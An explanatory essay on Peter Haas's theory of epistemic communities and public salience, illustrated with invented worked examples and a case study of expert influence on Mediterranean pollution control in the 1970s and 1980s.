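# Epistemic communities: when experts shape policy without broad public concern

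## What is an epistemic community, and what is public salience?

During the 1970s and 1980s, governments adopted some costly environmental rules that few voters seem to have asked for, including limits on pollution of the Mediterranean Sea and on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. One explanation is the influence of the experts who advised those governments. Political scientists call a network of such experts an epistemic community (after the Greek word for knowledge) if it meets certain conditions.

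According to this explanation, experts agreed and officials listened to them while most people were paying attention to other things. Writers often use the terms "epistemic community" and "public salience" loosely, so the definitions matter more than usual here.

### Haas's definition

In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) defined an epistemic community as "a network of professionals with recognized expertise and competence in a particular domain" who can also claim authority on the knowledge that policy in that domain requires. The members may come from several disciplines and need not be natural scientists, but they must have four things in common. An imaginary network of specialists on a polluted lake can illustrate these four things.

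- They share values, which give them a reason to act. The lake specialists think a lake ought to stay fit for fish and swimmers, even at some cost to nearby farms and factories.
- They share causal beliefs, meaning beliefs about what produces the problem and which action would reduce it. The specialists agree that phosphorus from sewage and fertiliser feeds blooms of algae, which use up the water's oxygen as they rot.
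- They share tests of validity, the criteria by which they weigh evidence among themselves. The specialists trust a phosphorus reading once a second laboratory has repeated it by the same method.
- They have a common policy aim, to which they apply their professional skills. The specialists want the government to cap the phosphorus that farms and towns may discharge.

Haas deliberately left truth off the list because he was studying the political influence of experts, whether or not their advice was correct. His father, the political scientist Ernst Haas, had written of epistemic communities whose beliefs outsiders could also test. The younger Haas was more sceptical and settled for tests internal to the group, since outsiders might accept that such tests exist without being able to apply them. An epistemic community can therefore be influential and wrong, and experts' success in persuading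 a government is no evidence that their science was sound.

### How it differs from other groups

Without some of the four parts, the lake specialists would be a more familiar kind of group. Haas set out the differences in two grids, which combine roughly as follows. A "no" means only that the feature does not define the group; individual members may still have it.

| Group | Shared values | Shared causal beliefs | Agreed body of knowledge | Common policy aim |
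|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic community | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Profession or discipline | no | yes | yes | no |
| Interest group or campaign | yes | no | no | yes |
| Government department | no | no | no | no |

Chemists agree about phosphorus and how to measure it, but their training doesn't commit them to clean lakes, and some work for fertiliser companies. Haas likewise argued that economists as a whole are too divided in their values to count as an epistemic community, but that a school within the profession, such as the Keynesians (who want governments to use spending and taxes to steady the economy), may well qualify.

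Haas distinguished epistemic communities from interest groups by how they would respond if new findings undermined the community's causal beliefs. Members of the community would withdraw from the policy debate, but an interest group would carry on. For example, a fertiliser makers' association and a campaign to save a lake from algae both know what they want from the government, and neither depends on a settled explanation of why the algae grow. Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, a survey of the research, interprets Haas as treating causal beliefs and tests of validity as the two essential parts of an epistemic community, because its authority as an adviser comes from them.

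The test is attractive but hard to use, because researchers can apply it only where the evidence did turn against the experts, which rarely happens when they need it to. Haas, who proposed the test, also observed that ties among members strengthen their commitments and discourage them from recanting, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that experts withdraw when the data change. Dunlop doubts that experts can stay so far from ordinary politics, because interest groups and rival scientists constantly argue with them and learn from them.

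Government departments are the hardest case, because members of an epistemic community often work in them. Haas distinguishes the community from the bureaucracy by what guides a person's conduct. According to Haas, bureaucratic bodies act largely to preserve their missions and budgets. A lake specialist who joins the water ministry, by contrast, brings a view of the problem that she held before she arrived and would keep if she left. In practice, an observer may struggle to tell her from a colleague who supports the phosphorus cap because it would enlarge the ministry.

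In the special issue's study of whaling politics, M. J. Peterson distinguished cetologists (scientists who study whales) from the managers of the whaling industry and from a lobbying coalition of environmentalists. All three groups took part in the same argument, but only the cetologists formed an epistemic community.

Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, adds that the policy aim must follow from the expert knowledge, because experts who seem to have another motive lose authority with officials. Real experts may not always meet that condition. Dunlop describes a survey of nuclear scientists in the United States and Europe by Mitchell and colleagues, who found that the scientists' policy preferences varied with their country and their position on the left–right spectrum. Some policy views that seem to follow from the evidence may therefore reflect the experts'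 existing politics.

Many writers skip these checks. Dunlop found some 638 publications that cite Haas's essay, from 54 disciplines, and reports that few of them identify a community by its four-part belief system. More often they use the phrase as a metaphor for any group of experts who give advice. Writers who say that "an epistemic community" achieved something may therefore mean much less by the term than Haas did.

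### Where the term came from

The idea of an epistemic community is older than the term. In 1935 Ludwik Fleck, a Polish physician and microbiologist, described the "thought collective", a group of people with a common style of thinking. In 1962 the historian of science Thomas Kuhn described scientific communities that work within a shared paradigm, a set of beliefs and methods. According to Cross, the sociologist Burkart Holzner first used the term "epistemic community" in 1968. Holzner and John Marx later applied it to people with a common faith in the scientific method. Haas thought this definition too broad, because people who all trust the scientific method can still interpret the same ambiguous data differently. Members of his communities are united by belief in particular findings or forms of knowledge.

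The term entered the study of international relations in the 1970s. Ernst Haas applied it to groups of scientists, and his student John Ruggie, in a 1975 article, combined it with the philosopher Michel Foucault's notion of an *episteme*, roughly the framework within which an age or a group makes sense of the world. For Ruggie, such a community could grow out of technical training, a shared scientific outlook or a common position in a bureaucracy. Officials who shared only a bureaucratic position might therefore have met Ruggie's definition, but they would also need the four shared elements to meet the 1992 definition, which Ernst's son Peter Haas worked out with Emanuel Adler, another of Ernst's students.

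### Public salience and its measures

Public salience is how much attention and importance the public gives to an issue. It is separate from opinion on the issue. If nearly everyone told a pollster that they favour a clean sea and then didn't think about the sea again for a year, support would be high but salience would be low.

Researchers usually measure salience by asking people, "What is the most important problem facing this country today?" George Gallup devised the question in the 1930s, according to the Political Psychology Research Group's *Priority*. Respondents answer in their own words, and an issue's salience is the share of people who name it. The economy tends to rank high. WashU's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits* covers 10,492 Americans who have answered a version of the question since 2023, and inflation and the cost of living were among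 the terms that came up consistently in all six waves.

The trouble is that the question measures two things at once. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, separates the importance of an issue from the degree to which it is a problem, and borrows a standard model of voting to do so. Each voter gives every issue a weight *b*, and the weights add up to 1. For every issue there is also a gap between what the voter wants, *S*, and what policy delivers, *Q*. The weight expresses importance and the gap expresses how much of a problem there is, so that in the simplest version

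importance as a problem = *b* × |*S* − *Q*|

and the voter names whichever issue has the highest product.

Suppose a voter gives the economy a weight of 0.5, defence 0.3 and the environment 0.2, and sees gaps of 1, 3 and 4. Multiplying each weight by its gap gives 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, so she names defence, although the economy matters most to her. If a peace treaty then shrinks the defence gap to 1, its product drops to 0.3 and she names the environment, although its weight and gap haven't changed.

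Wlezien found this kind of displacement in Gallup's American polls from 1945 to 2000. When mentions of foreign affairs, the economy or all other issues rose, mentions of the other two categories tended to fall. Between 1973 and 2000, economic mentions rose when the leading economic indicators worsened, and mentions of foreign affairs rose with Americans' dislike of Russia, a rough measure of how threatened they felt. Economic mentions climbed steeply through the 1970s and into the 1980s, when the first Mediterranean and ozone agreements were made. A low figure for the environment in an American poll of that time may therefore partly reflect worry about prices and jobs, and does not prove that people did not care about the environment.

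Rewording the survey question has had mixed results. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found that people gave very similar answers whether asked about the most important "problem" or the most important "issue". In their view, a good measure of importance "remains elusive". Johns, in *Measuring Issue Salience in British Elections*, found from 2005 election data that people often named whatever dominated the campaign, even when they knew little about it and it had little influence on their vote. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, tested a new version of the question that revealed more concern about global warming and the environment than the traditional wording had. Answers to the traditional question alone are therefore not enough to show that the public is indifferent.

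Researchers also count news stories and, more recently, internet searches. Search records capture what people do when no pollster is asking, but they can't be used to study the 1970s and 1980s.

### Attention among the public, among leaders and in the news

Counts of news stories need particular care because scholars use them as evidence of different things. In communication research, the number of stories that mention an issue measures its prominence in the news. *Measuring Issue Salience* (Epstein and Segal 2000) uses coverage to judge which issues are salient to political elites, because researchers cannot survey the justices of the US Supreme Court. Using the same counts to measure what ordinary people were thinking about requires a further inference.

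Officials, the press and the public can pay different amounts of attention to the same issue. Ministers may spend months on a treaty that newspapers ignore, and a run of stories in a serious newspaper may alarm a cabinet while most households never hear of the issue. The expert explanation requires officials to take an interest in an issue that the public largely overlooks. Heavy press coverage is therefore not enough to refute it, or diplomatic activity to confirm it, because only evidence about the public itself can show whether salience was low.

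An issue can have low salience among the public as a whole even when some people feel strongly about it. Political scientists call a group of voters with settled views on one topic an issue public. Ryan and Ehlinger (2023) used a new method to identify issue publics and concluded that they exist but are smaller than the idea might suggest. For example, anglers and bathers around a polluted lake could write to their representatives every week and never show up in a national poll.

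### A weak claim and a strong one

In the cases discussed here, experts succeeded in helping to build a regime, which in international relations means the principles, norms, rules and decision procedures by which states handle a shared issue. States can join a regime without acting on it, so compliance is a separate question. Haas (1989), in *Do regimes matter?*, an earlier study of the Mediterranean, counted a state as compliant when it adopted national policies that fitted the regime's norms. By this definition, a state can comply even if its policies don't make the water cleaner.

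The claim that experts can shape policy without broad public concern has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, experts can succeed without mass concern. A network that agrees on its advice and has access to officials, through a regular advisory channel or its own posts in government, can get costly policies adopted while public salience is low. In the strong form, experts need no publicity at all, and the outcome would have been the same without any headlines, campaigns or worried minorities.

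The weak claim can be true despite plenty of press coverage, and even an angry issue public, provided that most people were thinking about something else and the experts made a real difference to what governments did. Evidence that a minister acted because of a newspaper story casts doubt on the strong claim.

Haas did not make the strong claim. His theory centres on uncertainty among officials, who turn to experts when they cannot tell what a policy will do. Voters' attention is not part of his definition. He also thought that officials often need a crisis or shock before they ask for help, and that experts sometimes create the shock themselves, through scientific findings that reach the news and push both the public and policymakers to act. In those cases, publicity helped the experts get their way, and the weak claim holds only if the public's involvement was small or brief.

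## How can expert agreement become government policy?

Experts can't pass laws or sign treaties, so even the weak claim needs an explanation of how their agreement becomes government action. Haas explained this through uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalisation. Uncertain officials ask experts for advice, often after a shock. The experts interpret the problem and so help decide what the government's interest is. Some of them then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, and the policy outlasts the shock.

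### Why officials ask for advice

Political experience can help a minister predict how a rival government will vote, but it is much less help in judging a suspected threat to the ozone layer. Haas, citing the social theorist Jon Elster, notes that officials in that position can list the possible outcomes but can't put probabilities on them. Raw data would not help them much either, because they need someone to explain how a physical or social process works and what would follow from interfering with it.

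Officials may not notice that they need expert help, because government bodies tend to reuse old procedures. Haas mentions a Norwegian ministry that in the 1970s applied its oil tanker safety regulations to offshore oil rigs. A crisis can break such habits. It can also weaken the influence of ordinary politics, because leaders may not know who their allies are or which course will keep them in power.

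Haas's special issue drew on two schools of thought about when officials follow expert advice. Organisation theorists expect officials to defer to whoever can offer credible technical advice. Students of political power expect leaders to follow advice only when it serves goals they already had. Haas left room for both views. He accepted that officials sometimes consult experts to justify a decision, to excuse a delay or to have someone to blame later. But he thought that experts consulted for such reasons may still push policy towards goals the officials never had in mind. He did not estimate how often this happens. If it is rare, many apparent cases of expert influence are cases of politicians using experts to support what they already wanted to do.

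### How a new belief can change what a government wants

Haas argued that experts can change a state's interests, either by telling officials what is at stake for their country or by pointing out features of the problem from which officials can work this out. Many theories of international relations instead take a state's interests as given and explain how it pursues them.

An example with invented numbers shows how expert agreement could become policy. A government can build a sewage treatment plant for 100 million, and a clean coast would be worth 200 million to the country. Assume the plant would stop all of the country's own discharges and that its benefit is proportional to the share of the damage those discharges cause. Officials believe most of the pollution drifts in from abroad and their country's discharges cause only 10% of the damage. They expect a benefit of 20 million, so they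 do not build. Marine scientists then show them that the share is 70%, which raises the expected benefit to 140 million, and the officials build the plant.

The plant costs what it did before and the coast is worth what it was. Only the officials' belief about the cause has changed.

If *s* is the country's share of the damage, *V* the value of a clean coast and *C* the cost of the plant, the government builds when

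*s* × *V* > *C*

With these figures, officials build once they believe the share is above 50%. Advice that raised their estimate from 10% to 40% would teach them a great deal but change nothing that an outsider could see. This is one reason to agree with Dunlop that researchers should look for what officials learned from experts before looking for new policies. The formula also shows how much a causal belief can affect the decision. A campaign that left the officials' estimate at 10% and tried to make them care more about the coast would have to persuade them that the coast was worth over a billion.

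The plant was an easy case because the country could gain by acting alone. Suppose instead that two countries share the sea, each values its own coast at 200 million, and each one's discharges cause 40% of the damage to both coasts. A country that builds a plant alone pays 100 million for a benefit of 80 million. If both build, each pays 100 million for a benefit of 160 million, a net gain of 60 million. Officials who believe these figures have a reason to negotiate, which they would not have if they blamed the pollution on someone else. Yet each country would do better if only its neighbour built, since it would then get 80 million for nothing. Shared expert advice can therefore give both governments a reason to want a treaty but still leave both tempted to break it.

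Experts can also influence a decision by narrowing the options. Haas draws on the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that organisations usually settle for an option that is good enough rather than search for the best one. Whoever draws up the shortlist therefore has considerable power, even if a minister makes the final choice. If the marine scientists mention only a treatment plant and a longer outfall pipe, the officials may never consider closing the tannery that produces the worst of the waste.

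Expert agreement does not guarantee that governments will cooperate. Haas mentions research on international commodity agreements, where new knowledge produced a consensus that cooperation would not bring joint gains, and the attempt at coordination collapsed. Whether expert agreement leads to joint action depends on what the experts believe about cause and effect.

### Persuading officials and holding office

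Experts can turn their views into policy by persuading the decision-maker or by taking over the job themselves. The treatment plant gets built if the minister comes to believe the 70% figure. It also gets built if a marine scientist who already believed the figure takes over the sewage budget, even though nobody in the government has learned anything.

Haas included both routes, and he thought holding office made influence last. Governments were creating many more offices. According to figures he cites, 70 independent countries had 850 ministries around 1950, roughly 12 each, and 140 countries had 2,500 by 1975, nearly 18 each. Between 1972 and 1982, 118 countries set up agencies for the environment and natural resources. A new agency has to find specialists, and it has no old policy of its own to defend.

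Employing scientists in government is not enough to turn expert agreement into policy. The US federal government employed 123,927 scientific and technical staff in 1954 and 238,041 in 1983, but the studies of American policy and regulation that Haas reviewed found that scientists had at most a slight and passing influence. His explanation is that a common faith in the scientific method doesn't make scientists agree about policy or protect them from pressure by their employers. He argues that government jobs matter when the people in them share the epistemic community's particular beliefs about causes and remedies.

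Dunlop likewise holds that experts must both persuade officials and enter the bureaucracy for their knowledge to shape policy. If experts persuaded the government, ministers outside the network should start to use its reasoning and should keep the policy after the experts have gone. A policy that depended only on experts holding the right posts is at risk once others replace them.

Experts seem to have shaped policy on trade in services, such as banking or telecommunications, through persuasion. When the debate began, governments did not talk about services as a form of trade. According to William Drake and Kalypso Nicolaïdis, whose study Cross summarises, a community of specialists convinced them to bring services into the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main set of world trade rules at the time. The specialists' influence waned once governments accepted the idea, as one would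 expect if officials had adopted their reasoning and no longer needed them.

The relationship between experts and officials can also change over time, although an outside observer would see the same deference at every stage. Dunlop found in her research on growth hormones for livestock that European Commission officials first dealt with their experts in a calculating way and were later socialised into the experts' outlook. She adds that officials may adopt a group of advisers' ideas out of habit once the group has become part of the bureaucracy, especially on technical matters whose political stakes are low or hidden.

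Governments also choose which experts to appoint. Dunlop separates communities that formed among researchers from those that officials assembled, sometimes to justify a decision they had already made. She cites Amy Verdun's study of the Delors Committee, the group of monetary experts whom European leaders asked to work out how to reach monetary union, a goal the leaders had already set. When a government appoints experts because it already wants what they recommend, their presence in office is weak evidence that they caused the policy.

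### How an idea spreads between governments

The special issue's concluding essay, *Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program* (Adler and Haas, 1992), describes what happens to an idea across many governments. It divides the process into four stages: innovation, diffusion, selection and persistence.

Nuclear arms control illustrates the early stages, innovation and diffusion. Nuclear powers had never fought a nuclear war with each other, so leaders could not learn from experience how such a war might start or how to prevent it. According to *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992), an American community of specialists supplied causal theories and abstract models instead. These ideas then spread from the United States to other countries, above all to the Soviet Union, which had its own community of specialists. Ideas can spread this way through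 conferences, journals and joint research, or through officials who accept an idea and press it on their counterparts abroad.

At the selection stage, governments adopt one idea over others. In arms control, this stage produced the 1972 treaty that limited defences against ballistic missiles. Adler and Haas call experts catalysts at this stage. That modest term fits Haas's concession in his own essay that the distribution of power among states strongly affects how far their behaviour follows the experts' preferences, so a good idea has better prospects if a superpower supports it.

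Whether experts' influence lasts depends mainly on the institutions they helped to create. A secretariat keeps collecting data and calling meetings after ministers have lost interest. Haas expected an established group of experts to keep its position until a later crisis cast doubt on its advice. He also thought that cooperation could continue after the decline of the powerful states that might once have compelled it.

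### Why the process does not need voters

Officials discover that they don't understand a problem, specialists explain it, and a ministry acts on the explanation. Voters are not essential to any of these steps. In the treatment-plant example, the public's wishes affect the value of a clean coast, but the decision changed without any change in that value.

Low public salience may help experts shape policy. Haas expected experts to have more influence when officials were regulating an issue for the first time and had no strong views about it. A minister who has promised voters nothing on an issue can also change her mind without embarrassment. Haas reports that earlier studies of cooperation between officials of different governments found that the officials' working links weakened as issues became more salient and more like "high politics", the matters of security and power that leaders prefer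 to handle themselves. Those studies did not measure salience with opinion polls, so they are only indirect evidence about the general public.

Voters still have to tolerate the result. Somebody has to pay the 100 million, and a tax rise or a factory closure can draw public attention to an issue that had received little. The businesses that bear the cost also have to give way or lose the argument. They may follow the issue closely even when the public does not, and a lack of public pressure for the policy does not remove their resistance.

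Publicity can still start the process, as in the cases Haas allowed for in which experts' findings reach the news, but the later steps could take place in meetings that few people follow. To judge how much the public mattered, a researcher would need to know when people were paying attention as well as how many were. Expert influence is a more plausible explanation if news coverage faded before officials settled on a policy than if a public campaign lasted until ministers signed it.

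### What the theory predicts and how to test it

If Haas is right, several things should follow.

- Governments should comply more fully where members of the community hold office than where they do not.
- The content of a policy should match the experts' causal beliefs. If they blame sewage from towns, governments should build treatment plants and not merely write stricter rules for oil tankers. Haas thought that theories based on the power of states had little to offer on this point.
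- Cooperation should weaken when the experts stop agreeing or lose their access to officials. Where experts split into factions, Haas observed, governments have tended to settle the matter on political grounds.

He called the methods for testing these claims "straightforward but painstaking". A researcher first identifies the community's members by looking for names that recur on delegation lists, on background reports and among those who brief diplomats. Their early publications, testimony to legislatures, speeches and interviews show what they believed. If they use mathematical models, the researcher can check whether the models contain the same main variables and equations. The researcher then traces what the members did and when officials changed position, and asks which other credible outcomes the experts' influence ruled out.

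The treatment plant shows why the last step matters. The officials could have decided to build the same plant without ever meeting a marine scientist. If they still believed that their discharges caused 10% of the damage, but a tourist boom raised the value of a clean coast to 1.2 billion, they would expect a gain of 120 million and build the plant. Someone who saw only the plant and a group of scientists in favour of it would probably credit the scientists. Minutes and memoranda that recorded the officials' reasons could show whether the scientists or the tourist boom led to the decision.

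Haas also called for comparing countries where a community was active with those where it was not, and for comparing the periods before, during and after its activity. His earlier study, *Do regimes matter?*, argued that the Mediterranean regime empowered experts who then redirected their governments, and it allows a comparison of Algeria, Egypt, Italy and France. Such comparisons are stronger evidence than single cases, but they do not remove the problem of appointments, because a government that already cares about pollution may both hire more ecologists and build more treatment plants. If a ministry opposed the policy, then appointed members of the community and later changed its position, the experts are more likely to have caused the change than if it came before their appointment.

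### Does success define the community?

A researcher who starts from a successful treaty and labels the experts who supported it an epistemic community will nearly always find that such communities are influential, because the study leaves out experts whom governments ignored. The definition of an epistemic community makes this mistake easier because it requires "recognized expertise". If the only evidence of recognition is that officials took the experts' advice, the researcher has assumed the influence she set out to prove.

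The choice of cases adds to the worry. Dunlop regards Haas's own cases as extreme examples that show the most influence experts can have. Cross reports that Anthony Zito, a sceptic who studied European policy on acid rain, deliberately chose what he considered an easy test for the theory. Cases like these can show that experts sometimes influence government policy, but not how often they do.

Defenders of the theory can reply that none of the four things the members share depends on whether they influence policy. A researcher can therefore identify the community from papers and testimony that predate the decision, and can judge the members' recognition as experts by their standing in their profession. Cross treats communities as stronger or weaker, where much earlier work had asked only whether they existed. She proposes that more cohesive communities will have more influence. Researchers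 can test this because they can measure cohesion without knowing how the policy turned out.

Scholars have also found epistemic communities where international coordination failed. In Dunlop's studies of growth hormones and of a biotechnology product that raises milk yields, European and American communities interpreted the same scientific evidence differently, and each side used its own community to justify a different policy. Because each community was useful to its own side, these cases are weak evidence about experts nobody listened to. A harder test would select cohesive groups of well-regarded experts before anyone knew what governments would do, then count how many groups got the policies they wanted.

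## Did scientists win Mediterranean pollution control without public pressure?

Haas developed his explanation by studying the Mediterranean, then generalized it in 1992. For *Do regimes matter?* he carried out more than ninety interviews and searched United Nations archives to find out why governments that had quarrelled over pollution in the early 1970s were adopting similar policies against it a decade later. He concluded that ecologists and marine scientists had gained positions from which they could change what their governments wanted, and he found little sign that voters had asked for the change.

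The interviews alone would be weak evidence, because people who took part in a success tend to remember their own role as important. But Haas could also compare countries where scientists influenced government with countries where they did not.

### Why the coastal governments disagreed

The Mediterranean is nearly closed and exchanges water with the Atlantic only through the narrow Strait of Gibraltar. *Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Frantzi, 2007) gives estimates of 80 to 200 years for the sea's water to renew itself. Pollutants that do not break down can therefore stay in it for a long time.

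Haas recalls in *Environment*, a later survey of pollution treaties, that in the early 1970s Mediterranean officials did not know which pollutants their own countries were releasing, how concentrated these were in the sea, how they affected people's health or how to deal with them. Oil was the exception because anyone could see it, so until about 1974 governments worried mainly about tankers.

Scientists then identified many other pollutants at meetings and showed that the most important ones came from the land. That made the problem much harder politically, because limits on pollution from the land fall on a country's own towns, farms and factories rather than on shipping companies, many of them foreign, as limits on tankers do.

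In *Facteurs de progrès en coopération internationale pour l'environnement*, a review of Haas's 1990 book on the case, Le Prestre (1991) explains that all the coastal governments wanted a cleaner sea but disagreed about which pollutants to control and who should pay. Developing countries feared that pollution rules would slow their industrial growth. African governments also worried that foreign scientists working near their coasts would weaken their legal claims against polluting ships, and some suspected that a UNESCO oceanography programme was helping the superpowers find hiding places for submarines.

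Algeria was at first hostile to negotiating about marine pollution with the industrial countries, which it blamed for much of the world's poverty, although its government could see that its own coast was polluted. In May 1972 a mission from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization visited to advise the authorities on the problem, and a UN consultant described evil-smelling harbours, some with gas and oil bubbling to the surface.

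The Food and Agriculture Organization prepared a first draft treaty in 1974. Later that year the governments turned to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), which grew out of the 1972 UN environment conference in Stockholm. With help from forty of the region's marine experts, UNEP drew up a broader scheme, the Mediterranean Action Plan (Med Plan), which began with seven monitoring and research projects. According to Costa's *Environmental Cooperation in the Mediterranean*, sixteen coastal countries agreed to it in 1975.

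In 1976 governments signed the Barcelona Convention, a general promise to protect the sea, and two protocols that set out specific duties. One protocol covered emergencies such as oil spills. The other banned ships and aircraft from dumping substances on a "black list" and required a permit to dump those on a "grey list". A protocol on pollution from the land followed in 1980 and one on specially protected areas in 1982. The 1980 protocol is the most important for Haas's argument because it applied to domestic industry and sanitation, where governments had the most to lose.

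### How UNEP recruited the region's scientists

UNEP could not order any government to do anything. Its staff instead cultivated scientists who could press the case at home.

The convention defines pollution as any substance or energy that people put into the sea, directly or indirectly, and that harms or is likely to harm marine life, human health, fishing, water quality or people's enjoyment of the coast. Specialists in mercury, sewage bacteria and oil could all find their own subjects in it. Le Prestre says that UNEP combined everyone's point of view in the definition to hold its coalition together. The definition also suited the ecologists, who thought of the sea as one system and did not want a treaty about tankers alone.

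UNEP then gave the scientists practical reasons to take part. It paid for research, supplied instruments and trained technicians. It invited scientists to meetings as individuals rather than government delegates, so they could get to know one another and exchange results without official instructions. It also spread its regional centres among the participating countries as a reward for joining.

North African governments would have distrusted a French report on pollution, but they generally accepted UNEP's documents, and UNEP's funding allowed their own laboratories to make measurements. According to Le Prestre, Haas found that Algeria and Egypt came to support further protocols only after they had produced their own data. Including every country in the research caused delays and sometimes lowered its quality, but it produced figures that governments would believe.

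Many laboratories came to depend on UNEP's funds, so scientists may have allied with it for money rather than shared beliefs, and the two motives can be hard to tell apart from outside. But the funding does not explain why ministers listened, since a new instrument gave a marine biologist no more control over the sewage budget. Scientists linked UNEP to governments effectively only where they were well placed in national decision-making.

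The behavior of UNEP officials fits the theory less well. They knew that currents did not carry pollutants from one side of the sea to the other. According to Haas's book, they smiled and nodded when others described Mediterranean pollution as a common problem, because they wanted an agreement that covered the whole basin.

The treatment-plant example shows how much this error could matter. A government that knew its own discharges caused 90% of the damage to its coast would expect a benefit of 180 million from a plant that cost 100 million, and could sensibly build it without a treaty. A government that believed pollution drifted in from everywhere had more reason to negotiate. The belief in a common problem therefore helped to produce the treaty and strengthened the bargaining position of the North African countries, but the best-informed people did not share it. The experts' influence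 came partly from explaining the sea to officials and partly from not correcting a convenient mistake.

### What governments did where scientists held office

To test whether scientists made a difference, Haas compared their position in each country with its record of compliance with the Med Plan.

| Country | Position of the scientists | Conduct of the government |
|---|---|---|
| Algeria | Entered government after the early hostility | Came to support further protocols |
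| Egypt | Entered government | Came to support further protocols |
| France | Shaped domestic policy, while the foreign ministry controlled diplomacy | Stricter policy at home, guarded national interests abroad |
| Italy | Numerous, but with no effective environment ministry until 1986 | Slow to comply |
| Libya, Morocco, Tunisia | Environment offices in name only | Little compliance |

Frantzi similarly summarizes Haas's book as showing that countries with strong scientific experts got more deeply involved and became the plan's main supporters, while countries without such experts did not.

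Italy was richer than Algeria and had many more marine scientists, yet it was not among the first countries to act. Its scientists had no effective ministry to work through. This supports Haas's view that an epistemic community needs access to government as well as agreement among its members, and it counts against the idea that governments simply respond to what their country's scientists know.

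The French case shows that experts can have much influence over one part of an issue and little over another. French experts influenced pollution policy at home, but diplomats decided what France would say abroad, and they acted much as a student of power politics would expect. France was reluctant to supply figures on its radioactive discharges, and it blocked funding for studies that might weaken its position in the negotiations. A researcher could therefore underestimate the experts' influence by studying only the negotiations, or overestimate it by studying only domestic policy.

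Haas argued that the scientists had led Algeria and Egypt to adopt new goals. He cites a distinction by the organisation theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön between learning a better way to reach an existing goal and learning to pursue a different one. A government that joined a treaty to get laboratory equipment would have learned only a new way to get equipment, but its goals would have changed if it began to treat a clean coast as one of the purposes of its development policy.

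The comparison has two problems. First, the countries differed in more than the position of their scientists. Algeria was building petrochemical, paper and fertiliser works along its coast, so it may have had more pollution to worry about than Morocco or Tunisia, regardless of who ran its ministries. Second, Le Prestre detected "un soupçon de circularité" (a suspicion of circularity), because Haas's book did not make clear whether each country had an epistemic community or why one community prevailed over another.

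The circularity is less serious for some countries than for others. The dates when Italy got an effective ministry and when particular scientists took government posts in Algiers or Cairo are on record, and can be established without looking at pollution policy. Calling an environment office "nominal" is riskier, since it may be called that because it achieved nothing.

Le Prestre adds that these communities seemed most effective in developing countries, where few others could challenge what their members said. The Algerian and Egyptian scientists may therefore have owed some of their influence to the lack of rival experts. Marine scientists in a country with a large chemical industry and its own laboratories could not count on that advantage.

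### Pressure from France and the benefits of joining

France was the strongest Mediterranean power and might have imposed the plan on its weaker neighbours. It helped fund the project, including 48% of the action fund for the Blue Plan, a long-term study of development around the sea. If French pressure explained why Algeria came to support the plan, Algeria should have become more cooperative when it depended more on France.

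Algeria came to support the plan as France became less able to coerce it. Haas used trade figures to show that, over this period, France's share of Algerian imports fell from 32% to 23% and its share of Algerian exports fell from 22% to 13.4%. The plan also continued, and gained support from weaker states, after French dominance in the region had declined.

Marxist writers on development would make a related argument, that the rich northern countries together forced their preferences on the poor southern ones. Haas rejected this because the negotiated texts were compromises that gave both sides much of what they wanted.

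Those compromises suggest another possibility, that governments joined because they expected to gain. The 1980 protocol set limits at the point of discharge for the most dangerous pollutants, but regulated the others according to the quality of the water that received them. A factory on a clean stretch of coast could therefore discharge more of these less dangerous pollutants than the same factory beside a polluted bay. Since the southern coasts were cleaner, Le Prestre notes, the compromise favoured the industries of the developing countries. UNEP's instruments and training were a further inducement.

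Haas answered that officials in developing countries had at first objected to negotiating with the industrial North much more than they objected to a polluted sea, so a common interest in clean water was not enough to bring them into talks. He added that officials who did not know what their countries were discharging could not calculate what they would gain by stopping.

Two more points support his view. First, the Med Plan did not do much to help states check on one another. Political scientists who explain cooperation by calculated benefit often point to such checking, because it makes cheating less attractive. Technical experts merged the national figures on land-based pollution to hide who was responsible for what, and as late as the mid-1980s the published data on water quality covered whole regions of the sea to avoid embarrassing particular states. Second, the inducements were available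 to all the southern countries, including Libya, Morocco and Tunisia, which did little. The inducements therefore cannot by themselves explain why only some of those countries changed course.

Economic calculation is still part of the explanation. The favourable terms probably made it easier for Algerian scientists to persuade their colleagues, who could support the protocol without fearing for the country's factories. If the 1980 protocol had imposed the same limits everywhere, the scientists would have had a harder job, and it is unclear from this case whether they would have succeeded.

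### Did the public demand action?

Haas also considered whether governments had acted because their citizens had come to care more about the environment. Ronald Inglehart and Lester Milbrath had described the spread of environmental values in wealthy societies during these years. This might explain a change in French policy, but it is a poor explanation for Algeria and Egypt, which were not wealthy and whose governments did not depend on competitive elections.

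Even in the more open societies, Haas found little public pressure to protect the Mediterranean. For France, he consulted an index of periodicals for 1973 to 1975 and a study of the ecology movement's political ideas, and concluded that French environmental concern was not mainly about the Mediterranean. For Greece, he used a compilation of surveys of Athenians. A 1979 article reported only four small environmental groups in Israel.

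This evidence is too thin to support the claim. The periodicals index measures press coverage rather than readers' opinions, and the Greek surveys left out fishing towns and resorts because they covered only the capital. A count of environmental groups misses people who worried about pollution but didn't form a group. Haas had evidence on opinion in only three of the eighteen participating countries he counted. The evidence makes a mass movement for a clean Mediterranean unlikely, but it does not show how much attention the public paid to the issue in each country.

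Some people around the Mediterranean did protest against pollution. In 1972 Corsicans demonstrated in Ajaccio against waste that the Italian chemical company Montedison was dumping at sea, according to Wikiwand's *Aleria standoff*. The French government took the matter seriously enough that its foreign ministry paid for a scientific mission that autumn to the dumping area north of Cap Corse, which Michel describes in *Rejets en Méditerranée de résidus de fabrication d'oxyde de titane*. It was the third visit by French scientists in about ten weeks.

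New Zealand Press Association's *Pollution prosecution* reported that in April 1974 judges in Livorno gave Montedison's chairman, managing director and three other senior officials suspended sentences of three months and twenty days each. They had polluted the Ligurian Sea with "red mud", the residue of titanium oxide production. During the trial, a fishermen's representative alleged that catches off northern Corsica had fallen by 47 tons in 1972–73. Newspaper readers in New Zealand could follow the case almost two years before the Barcelona Convention.

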